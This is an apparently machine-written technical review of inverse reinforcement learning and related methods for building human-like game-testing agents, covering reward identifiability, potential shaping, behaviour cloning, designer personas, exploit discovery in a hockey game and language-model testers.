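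*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. With the full set of experts, only the correct discount factors could reproduce their behaviour. With just two experts in the simplest test environment, every combination of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward function that fitted the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of these reward functions did poorly on new tasks.

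Researchers can also learn the model of human error from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* does this with supervised learning, training a program on examples of behaviour labelled with the rewards behind them. A game studio could give testers specific goals, such as checking every wall from two sides, and record what they do. The program would then learn what forgetting, exploring and changing one's mind look like for each goal. But it would learn only about goals the studio had thought of, and people might test differently when following instructions.

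Another approach relies less on moves that look like errors. Islam describes a method called CCHAL, which ranks complete demonstrations by quality and uses the ranks to weight individual decisions. It also compares expert and non-expert behaviour to find the decisions that matter most. On three hospital datasets and one student dataset, it did better than the earlier methods in the comparison. In those fields, a patient's recovery or a student's test score helps show which demonstrations were good. The number of bugs a tester finds is a less reliable guide to the quality of a demonstration, since a careful check of a working wall finds none.

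### Rewards that no recording can tell apart

Now suppose that the model of the tester is exactly right and the supply of recordings is unlimited. Several reward functions can still fit.

If a method assumes that the player is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything the player does. MLIRL can usually rule out this reward, because under it the Boltzmann model gives each of six actions a probability of one sixth, and few testers play that randomly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another trivial solution for an optimal player, which rewards only the action the player takes in each state.

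Potential shaping creates alternatives that are harder to reject. It starts with a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state and is zero once the game has ended. The new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the reward can depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the state and action. Reduce the key-and-door game to three states: the avatar has no key, it has the key, or the game is over. The tester cares only about opening the door, which is worth 10 points. Let the potential be 8 when the avatar has the key and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.95:

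| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without the key | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key | 0 | 0 + 0.95 × 8 − 0 = 7.6 |
| Wait with the key | 0 | 0 + 0.95 × 8 − 8 = −0.4 |
| Open the door | 10 | 10 + 0 − 8 = 2 |

Under the original reward, taking the key and then opening the door is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. Under the shaped reward it is worth 7.6 + 0.95 × 2, which is also 9.5. If the tester waits once before taking the key, both totals fall to about 9.03.

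Shaping lowers all the Q-values in a state by that state's potential. Once the tester has the key, opening the door at once has a Q-value of 10 and waiting first has a Q-value of 9.5. After shaping, the values are 2 and 1.5. The Boltzmann model depends only on the difference, which is 0.5 in both cases, so it predicts the same behaviour. The recordings therefore fit both a tester who wants only the door and one who seems to want the key almost four times as much as the door.

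Cao and colleagues worked out the full range of reward functions that fit a known policy. They assume a player who gets a small bonus for varying their actions, which leads to choices much like those of the Boltzmann model. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function fits the policy and gives the states those values:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) + v(s)

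The parameter λ sets the size of the bonus and corresponds to 1/β. Because v can take any value in each state, the rewards have one free number per state. The key-and-door board has up to 120 game states and six actions, which gives up to 720 unknown rewards. The policy provides 600 independent facts about them, which leaves 120 undetermined. Setting v to zero describes a player who considers only the next action.

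Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a matching result for the Boltzmann model. If rewards can depend on the next state, the policy determines them up to potential shaping and one other kind of change. That change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, and assigns any reward to outcomes that can't happen. Recordings also contain no information about parts of the game that no player can reach.

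Players who never make mistakes reveal even less, because they show only which action is best. How often a Boltzmann player chooses each action also shows how close the alternatives are in value. But this information is only as reliable as the model of the player's errors, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-like.

The study's features remove much of this freedom, because a reward function has to be a weighted sum of contacts. Waiting isn't a contact, for example, so no feature can represent the −0.4 in the table. Without it, the reward function with 7.6 for the key and 2 for the door gives Q-values of 2 for opening the door and 1.9 for waiting first, once the avatar has the key. With β at 5 and only these two options, the tester opens the door at once 62% of the time, compared with 92% under the original reward.

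The only evidence in the recordings of which reward is correct would then be how often the tester hesitates after taking the key, but the tester might also stop there to write something down.

The ambiguity does no harm if the level stays the same. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent needs only a reward function with the right optimal policies, and all the shaped versions share the same optimal policies. A studio that wants to repeat a tester's checks on the same level doesn't have to know whether the tester wanted the key or the door.

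### What play on other levels can reveal

The ambiguity matters when actions have different results on the new level. Suppose a bug there lets the avatar open the door without the key. An agent with the original reward opens it at once for 10 points. The shaping formula also gives 10 for this move, so an agent that knew the potential would do the same. But an agent that has learned only the two weights, and applies the door's weight with or without the key, fetches the key first, because under those weights it earns 9.5 points that way and only 2 by opening the door at once. It therefore never tries the door without the key.

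Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem arises more generally. When the same action in the same state has different outcomes in the old and new environments, a reward function that fits the old one perfectly can assign that action any reward in the new one. A bug changes the outcome of an action, so this uncertainty affects the moves that a tester agent most needs to try. However, the theorem allows rewards to depend on the next state in any way, and contact features leave far less freedom.

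Observing the same person in different environments can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different known discount factors, determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and for three experts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that a reward function transfers even if it is only partly identified.

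*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are too similar for recordings from both to settle what the tester wanted. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward function, the recordings can't rule that function out. In the three-state example, moving the key and the door to other squares doesn't help, because the same actions still lead from one state to the next.

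A level on which the door opens without the key helps show whether the tester wanted the key or only the door, because a tester who wants only the door will go straight to it. But the theorems assume that the player knows how each environment works. If the tester hasn't discovered the bug, they will fetch the key as usual, and the program will count this as evidence that they wanted the key.

Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing which environments to observe. It first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the uncertain parts of the reward function. They tested it on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 trajectories as a method that took the mazes in turn did with 100.

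The method often chose unsolvable mazes. When the simulated expert couldn't reach any goal, it moved at random, which showed that none of the other squares had special value. Similarly, a studio could wall off the door on one level and record what testers do when they can't win. Changing a level is usually easier than recording more play, which is the situation Villin and colleagues had in mind.

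They also tested learned rewards on 1,000 new environments with 20 states each. Each method had learned from 100 trajectories in a varied set of environments, or in only one environment from that set. Lower numbers are better:

| What the agent learned from | Worst loss on new environments (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Environments chosen for information | 12.6 |
| All environments in turn | 19.6 |
| One environment, learning the reward | 24.4 |
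| One environment, copying the expert's moves | 20.0 |

A reward function learned in a single environment thus did worse in new ones than the copied moves. IRL's main advantage over copying is supposed to be that rewards transfer, but in this experiment that advantage required observing several environments. The experiment used separate features for each state, though, so contact features might transfer better. Ariyurek and colleagues also learned each tester's goals from three levels rather than one.

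More recordings can't always settle what the tester wanted. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for new environments includes an error from aspects of the reward that none of the observed environments reveal. For instance, if no recorded level contains a fire, more recordings of the same levels won't show how a tester would treat one.

### One false wall becomes every wall

The learned reward function can also be wrong about the new level even when it is right about the old one. Testers exploit the bugs they find. Arıyürek and colleagues describe a tester who discovers a wall that lets the avatar through and then tries to take other objects through it. MGP-IRL does not distinguish this wall from others, so the agent tries the same thing on walls in general. Arıyürek calls the resulting test goal ill-formed.

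The mistake happens because the features leave out positions, which also lets them carry over to other levels. If the tester pushes a water bucket into the false wall on a level with 27 walls, the program records contact between a bucket and a wall, with a criterion of 4% of the walls. On a level with 36 walls, the agent then has to push the bucket into one or two walls, and any of them count.

If the avatar can push the bucket but not pull it, a bucket against a solid wall may be stuck there. The agent then can't put out the fire or complete any later goal that depends on putting it out.

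The ill-formed goal still has some use. Game B has a wall that wrongly lets the bucket in, and an agent that pushes buckets into walls might find a bug like it. But if only one of the 36 walls is faulty, a single attempt on a random wall has a 1 in 36 chance of success. The tester had a more efficient plan, which was to look for a false wall by walking and fetch the bucket only after finding one.

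To express that plan, the features would need to record when something unexpected happens. The study's oracle can already detect when the avatar is on the same square as a wall. A program could run the oracle while replaying the tester's recording and mark that wall as false from that moment on. A feature could then reward pushing a bucket into a marked wall but not an unmarked one. On a new level, no walls would be marked at the start, so the agent would have to find a false one before it could earn the reward. Ariyurek and colleagues did not try this.

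Such marks would make the memory larger. Each wall would be untested, solid or false, so 27 walls would have 3²⁷ configurations, about 7.6 trillion instead of 134 million. The agent would also need the oracle during play, and the oracle detects only violations of constraints a developer has written. By the time the agent marks a wall as false, it has already found the main bug, so the marks would help only in testing the bug's consequences, such as whether a player can get the bucket out of the level.

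What surprises the tester may also differ from what the oracle marks as surprising. A tester who has misunderstood the rules, for example, may investigate a door that works correctly. The recording would show the extra attention, but the program would have no mark from the oracle to explain it.

Collecting enough evidence about any one goal is also hard, because testers would have to pursue the same goal in several runs. The 427 recordings average about 28 per tester, or two to three per level for each tester. If a tester at a fork chooses a wall three times as often as a door, it takes roughly 17 choices to rule out no preference. With β at 1, it takes about 80 choices to estimate the difference between the two weights to within half a point.

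Testers have little reason to repeat a check this often, since they are done with it once the result is clear. A repeated run also differs from the first because the tester remembers what they found. A tester who has already found a false wall may go straight to it or ignore it, and neither choice shows how they searched.

A studio could combine recordings from several people, but this helps only if they share a goal and have similar beliefs about the game. It could also have each tester pursue one objective on many levels, with the bugs in new places each time. The tester would then face the same uncertainty on every level, and the variety of levels would help narrow down the reward function. This would take much more of the testers' time than the unscripted play in the study.

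## Other ways to make game agents act like people

Inferring a tester's goals is hard because many goals can explain the same play. A studio that only wants agents to act like people can instead train them to copy the moves in its recordings, have a designer write the goals, or use the recordings to guide an agent that already has a reward.

| Method | What it needs from people | What carries over to a new level |
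|---|---|---|
| Inferring the reward | Full recordings | Goals that refer to objects the new level also has |
| Copying moves | Full recordings, and often corrections | Reactions to familiar surroundings |
| Designer-written styles | A designer's choice of rewards, sometimes with statistics about players | The style, if the agent can find a way to express it there |
| Rewards or limits taken from recordings | A few good recordings | Recorded situations or movements that recur there |

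### Copying moves one at a time

In behaviour cloning, an agent learns from recorded states and actions to predict the action a person would take in a given state. If testers usually step right when the key is on their right, the agent learns to do the same. This method needs neither a reward function nor the game's transition probabilities.

Lin (2025) explains in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* that a cloned policy has trained only on the expert's states. When the agent plays, its own moves determine which states it reaches, so a small mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state, where its predictions get worse and it drifts further away.

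Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of familiar states and never gets back on course. In a run of 100 actions, it has a 37% chance of making no mistake at all. On average, 37 of the 100 actions come at or after the first mistake. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the agent would make only one on average. Doubling the run to 200 actions roughly triples the number of actions at or after the first mistake, to about 114. An agent with a reward function can also make a mistake, but the reward still applies in the state it reaches, so it can plan from there.

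A method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) reduces the problem by collecting data from the agent's mistakes. The agent plays, an expert supplies the right actions for the states it reached, and the program adds these pairs of states and actions to the training data.

In 2022, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues at the game company Electronic Arts (EA) used DAgger in a tool meant to let level designers change a level and quickly see how an agent copes (*Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning*). The designer plays the level, watches the agent try it, and takes the controller back to correct its mistakes.

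The agent receives the positions of the goal and other important objects relative to itself, along with a small 3D map of its surroundings, so its reactions can still make sense when the layout changes.

Sestini and colleagues compared this agent with two that used reinforcement learning. One had a simple reward for getting closer to the goal, and the other had a hand-tuned reward for reaching a series of sub-goals on the way. A smaller distance means a path closer to the demonstrations:

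| Task | Agent | Reached the goal | Reached it after changes | Training time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door with a button | Imitation | 95% | 96% | 1 minute | 6.8 |
| Door with a button | Simple reward | 91% | 90% | 5 hours | 8.4 |
| Door with a button | Tuned reward | 95% | 90% | 4.5 hours | 8.1 |
| Complex route | Imitation | 90% | – | 4 minutes | 7.7 |
| Complex route | Simple reward | 0% | – | 18 hours | 28.1 |
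| Complex route | Tuned reward | 92% | – | 14 hours | 9.5 |
| Changing city | Imitation | 81% | 78% | 13 minutes | 46.1 |
| Changing city | Simple reward | 0% | 0% | 16 hours | 80.2 |
| Changing city | Tuned reward | 86% | 87% | 4 hours | 16.8 |

The imitation agent trained far faster in every task. For the third task, which involved the most change, the researchers recorded demonstrations in an unfinished city and tested the agents in one that changed every two seconds. They describe the tuned agent's results there as slightly better, but its path was almost three times as close to the demonstrations as the imitation agent's. A good reward preserved the route better than copied moves did, which supports the case for learning rewards. However, a person had to write this reward, and the researchers consider that infeasible for a designer.

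These distances are the study's only measure of likeness, and they compare the agent with the person who demonstrated the route, not with players in general. The experiments also didn't count bugs. In the complex-route task, reinforcement learning found a different way to the goal. Sestini and colleagues didn't want that in this task, but they note it would be very useful for detecting exploits, which are tricks that give players an unintended advantage.

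In a survey, 16 professional designers rated what they would want from a game-testing agent that learns from demonstrations, on a scale of 1 to 7. Exploring beyond the demonstrations to find bugs got the highest average, 6.81. Exact imitation got 4.56, the second lowest of the nine averages.

### Styles written by designers

In product design, a persona is a fictional typical user, often based on interviews. Game researchers adapted the idea to describe types of player from gameplay data. Unlike those descriptions, procedural personas are agents that can play a game. *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (Holmgård, Green and colleagues, 2018) gives each persona a utility function, which scores what a certain type of player cares about and so serves as a reward function.

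In the key-and-door game, a hurried persona might get 10 points for opening the door and lose half a point for each move. A thorough one might get a point for each new wall. A designer can write the utility function, or it can be estimated from observed play, for example with IRL.

A procedural persona has the same goals throughout a run. Ariyurek and colleagues (*Playtesting*, 2021) introduced developing personas, which move from one goal to another as they play. Each goal has its own weights for game events and a criterion for completing it. MGP-IRL extracts test goals with almost the same structure from a player's recording, so it could in principle create a developing persona from that recording.

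The same work also addresses the tendency of agents to take a good path every time once they have found it. Its Alternative Path Finder trains on paths from earlier runs and adjusts the reward to favour different ones. In experiments on GVG-AI games and the shooter Doom, it kept agents from repeating a path.

Ariyurek and colleagues conclude that developing personas give designers information that procedural personas can't. But developing personas aren't necessarily human-like, since a hand-written persona is only as realistic as the designer's understanding of players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from September 2026, also treats variety and representativeness as separate questions, and considers comparisons with human trajectories necessary for assessing representativeness.

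*Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) uses data from real players to set the range of styles. Its agent, CARMI (Configurable Agent with Relative Metrics as Input), needs only a few statistics from each game, such as the number of shots per turn. Studios often log these already, while full recordings take more bandwidth and storage. The researchers decided against IRL because they had neither full trajectories nor much data, and because IRL usually assumes that all the players in the data play similarly.

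CARMI compares each statistic with those of other players on the same level:

z = (player's value − average of all players) / standard deviation

Suppose players average 2 shots per turn on one level and 3 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. Someone with z = −2 fires 1 shot per turn on the first level and 2 on the second, which is fewer than almost everyone else on each level.

Every training game starts with a new set of target z-values. The agent earns a reward when it gets closer to the targets and loses points at the end for the remaining distance. After training, a designer can get any style from the same agent by entering different targets. A new level doesn't require player statistics, because the agent should have learned what each target means in play.

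The researchers tested CARMI on a turn-based shooter in which three heroes fight up to seven enemies. They had data from 25 players on seven training levels and two new ones. They divided the players into three groups by style and had the agent imitate each group. These were the win rates:

| Group | Players, training levels | Players, new levels | Agent, training levels | Agent, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
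| 1 | 75% | 100% | 52% | 75% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% | 67% | 52% |

The agent won less often than the players, but its win rates changed in the same direction as theirs. A designer using only the agent would have concluded that the new levels were easier for groups 1 and 2 and harder for group 3, as the players' results also suggest. The evidence for group 3 is weak, however, because the players' 75% win rate has a margin of 25 points in either direction.

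The agent's overall similarity to the players carried over less well to new levels. The researchers measured how far the spread of each agent's statistics was from the players', using a divergence that is zero for a perfect match. On the training levels, CARMI scored 6.7 and an agent trained only to win scored 10.2. On the new levels, they scored 9.7 and 9.5, so CARMI's advantage disappeared. The new-level scores are rough estimates because they rely on only 50 human games.

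Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues claim that CARMI's play styles are human-like, as measured by its statistics, but they don't claim that its behaviour is. This matters for testers because a target such as "bumps into more walls than most testers" would work on a level of any size but wouldn't make the agent try the door before getting the key.

### Rewarding situations from expert play

Lin worked with the company Ubitus on computer-controlled drivers for a racing game. The project had limited gameplay video and no direct access to the game's internal data, such as speed. Drivers trained with behaviour cloning didn't cope with hazards such as water pits. Neither did those trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards an agent for play that a second program can't tell apart from an expert's.

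Lin then had a program read the speed from the screen and used it as a reward. The resulting agent was fast but zigzagged on straights and took corners too wide. To improve its style, Lin used expert recordings to create a different reward:

1. A program sorts video frames into groups of similar situations.
2. It lists the situations that occur in expert play and the actions the expert takes in them.
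3. The agent earns a reward for reaching a listed situation, and a larger one for also taking the expert's action.

| Driver | Average lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| All human players | 41.9 |
| Professional player | 35.4 |
| Agent with speed reward | 37.4 |
| Agent with reward from six demonstrations | 36.2 |
| Agent with reward from the best demonstrations | 35.5 |
| Agent with reward from overly cautious players | 52.0 |

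Two expert runs were enough for the agent to come close to the professional's time. The agent that learned from overly cautious players drove slowly, which suggests that the method transfers driving style rather than just making agents faster. Lin also shows that agents with the demonstration reward drove straighter and took the inside of corners. However, this evidence consists of lap times and driving paths, and a fast lap doesn't necessarily look human.

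This method avoids the ambiguity of IRL because it treats every situation in a good recording as worth reaching, without trying to work out what the driver wanted. On a different track, many of those situations might never occur. For game testing, the reward would also need something like a repetition limit, or an agent could keep collecting it by standing next to the same wall.

Lin argues that identifying clearly non-human behaviour is often easier than defining human behaviour. In another experiment, on 14 games in a 3D environment, agents lost points for returning to a situation from the previous eight steps. This reduced unnatural movement such as shaking and spinning by 7% to 99%, depending on the game. The agents' scores rose in five games and fell in eight.

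A penalty like this could interfere with testing, because a tester who steps back and forth between two walls to check both would lose points.

### Building behaviour from human movements

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the actions an agent can choose. In its method, macro action quantisation (MAQ), a neural network first compresses short sequences of human actions into a numbered list of typical movements. A reinforcement-learning agent then learns which number to choose in each state. The network converts that number into a sequence of actions suited to the state, and the agent completes the sequence before choosing again.

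The agent still tries to get as much reward as possible, but its movements must resemble human ones. Sequences of nine actions, the longest the researchers tried, worked best.

Guo and colleagues tested MAQ on robotics tasks rather than games. A simulated robot hand had to open a door, hammer in a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. Each task came with 25 human demonstrations. The researchers added MAQ to three reinforcement-learning algorithms (IQL, SAC and RLPD) and also trained a behaviour-cloning agent.

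Nineteen judges then watched pairs of videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was human. An agent that looked exactly like a person would fool them half the time. The table also gives a similarity score for the sequence of states. A score of 1 means the agent is as close to the human demonstrations as those demonstrations are to each other, and 0 means it is no closer than an agent acting at random.

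| Agent | Fooled the judges | Similarity to human states | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD with MAQ | 39% | 0.56 | 52% |
| SAC with MAQ | 34% | 0.56 | 28% |
| IQL with MAQ | 32% | 0.63 | 39% |
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 0.16 | 11% |
| RLPD | 24% | 0.10 | 68% |
| SAC | 19% | −0.49 | 19% |
| IQL | 13% | 0.21 | 14% |

MAQ made all three algorithms look more human. In a second test, where the judges also compared agents with each other, human demonstrations won 74% of their comparisons and RLPD with MAQ won 71%. However, the judges could still often tell this agent from a person, as they picked the human in 61% of the first test's direct comparisons.

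The agents trained and performed on the same four tasks, so the study doesn't show how well the movements would carry over to a new level. A tester agent might also be unable to try actions that nobody performed in the recordings. If nobody ever hit the key with the sword, for example, the list of movements might not include a way to do it, and the agent would then miss any bug that action causes.

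### When judges, distances and bug counts disagree

In the robot-hand results, RLPD with MAQ fooled the most judges, IQL with MAQ was the most similar to the demonstrations, and RLPD alone completed the most tasks. Plain IQL beat behaviour cloning on all four average similarity scores, but the judges found behaviour cloning more human-like in both tests. The difference in the judges' responses may be due to chance, because behaviour cloning fooled them in about 18 of its 76 comparisons with a human (24%) and plain IQL in about 10 of 76 (13%).

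Still, judges and distance measures can disagree for good reasons. Guo and colleagues score the similarity of states with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to find their best match. If an agent follows a human path but freezes for ten seconds halfway, the method can match the whole pause to a single moment in the human recording. The distance then barely changes, although a judge would notice the pause immediately.

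The study's other type of distance, the Wasserstein distance, compares how often different states or actions occur. It ignores their order, as does the cross-entropy score in the tester study.

Judges also react to small details. Plain RLPD opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of the hand and never gripped it properly. One judge described the hand as "glitching" through the handle. A brief oddity like this barely changes an average over a whole run.

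However, judges can't see what an agent is trying to do, so they may accept natural-looking movement that achieves nothing or reject a sensible check because it looks strange. For instance, Zambetta and colleagues' Super Mario controller closely matched the expert's feature totals, but most viewers didn't think it played like a human.

Bug counts add a third ranking. Suppose a tester has missed one faulty wall on a level with 27 walls, and three agents then play the level:

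| Agent | Distance from the tester's path | Looks human | Finds the faulty wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the tester's route, freezing at every wall | Small | No | No |
| Moves naturally but tries different walls | Large | Yes | Possibly |
| Tries every wall in order at full speed | Large | No | Yes |

The same conflict appeared in Game C of Ariyurek and colleagues' study, where Sarsa resembled the testers more closely than tree search did but found fewer bugs.

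### Testing a hockey goalie

EA's human testers look for exploits in the computer-controlled goalie of its ice hockey game NHL 26, and they have to repeat the work whenever the goalie's behaviour changes. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do part of this work, using a development version of the game.

The agents get a reward for every goal, with smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for shots with a good chance of scoring. They learn from their own play, without human recordings. To limit them to strategies that a person could carry out, the researchers gave them the same controls as a human player, let them act only once every five frames and kept them from moving the control sticks too abruptly.

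In 20 separate runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, every agent settled on an exploit that used one of two types of shot. The researchers' method, RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for strategies similar to those of earlier agents. Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within two metres of each other. This resembles the repetition limit in the tester study, but it applies from one agent to the next rather than within a single run.

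Ten rounds of training took 14 hours on one computer, and 30 rounds took 48 hours. When Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. These exploits still worked because the researchers used an outdated version of the game. They don't report how many exploits the testers had found in total, so it isn't clear what share the agents would have missed.

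Some agents scored without taking a shot. The researchers hadn't expected this, and their program didn't record these strategies at first. A human tester's recordings might not have included them either.

People still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are just good hockey, and they have to check any fixes. Two series of runs found partly different strategies, so if an exploit doesn't appear in a new series, the agents may have missed it.

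### Agents with adjustable styles

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, describe agents developed at Sony whose style a user can change while they play. The agents maximise a fixed reward for the task plus a weighted sum of rewards for different styles:

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + … + θₙrₙ(s, a)

The weights θ are part of the agent's input, so changing them doesn't require retraining the agent. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, a positive weight on one style makes the agent protect its tyres, while a negative weight makes it drift through corners. In the action game Horizon Forbidden West, 18 styles cover choices such as which weapon to use.

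In Capobianco and colleagues' work, designers define the style rewards, and the agents learn from their own play. The aim is for the agents to follow the requested style while still completing the main task, not to resemble particular players.

The style rewards have the same form as the linear reward functions in IRL. A studio could in principle estimate a tester's weights from recordings and give them to an agent that had already trained with many different weights, so it wouldn't have to train a new policy for each tester. But the Horizon Forbidden West agent trained mainly with one active style at a time, because choosing all 18 weights independently had worked poorly. It might struggle to imitate a tester who cares about several things at once.

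### Language models as testers

Language-model agents can test a game from written instructions, without recordings of earlier testers. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that the agent TITAN, which had outscored human testers in an experiment with planted bugs, also succeeded in 95 of 100 runs on two commercial online role-playing games and found four previously unknown bugs. Eight quality-assurance pipelines have adopted it.

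People still did better in two other comparisons in the survey. On a set of 20 games, agents that worked through the visual interface had success rates of 68% to 76% with ten attempts, compared with 92% for people. Most of the agents' failures involved real-time timing or small interface elements. In another study, on finding problems in interactive 3D worlds, a team of six small models with a larger model as reviewer completed 55.9% of 213 tasks, compared with 83.4% for people.

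The larger model completed 54.9% of the tasks by itself, at 4.6 times the cost of the team. A studio might therefore use cheap agents to explore and an expensive one to review what they find.

The newest general models are much better at unfamiliar games than these results might suggest. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without written instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.95 on it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72, but these scores depend on the software around the model. With the benchmark's standard setup, they were 54.82 and 79.26. However, ARC-AGI-3 measures playing ability, and a skilled player can still miss bugs.

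Recognising a fault is a separate task. In PlaytestArena, an agent plays browser games and judges whether they meet a list of requirements. Across 200 games, its judgments agreed with those of people 87.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66.

Language models can also imitate different types of tester. MIMIC-Py, a testing tool that works with three games including Minecraft, lets users give each agent a personality that affects how it explores. This can make the tests more varied, but according to the survey, a written personality is not a validated model of real players. Researchers would still need human trajectories to check how closely the agents resemble real players, even if the agents never learned from those trajectories.
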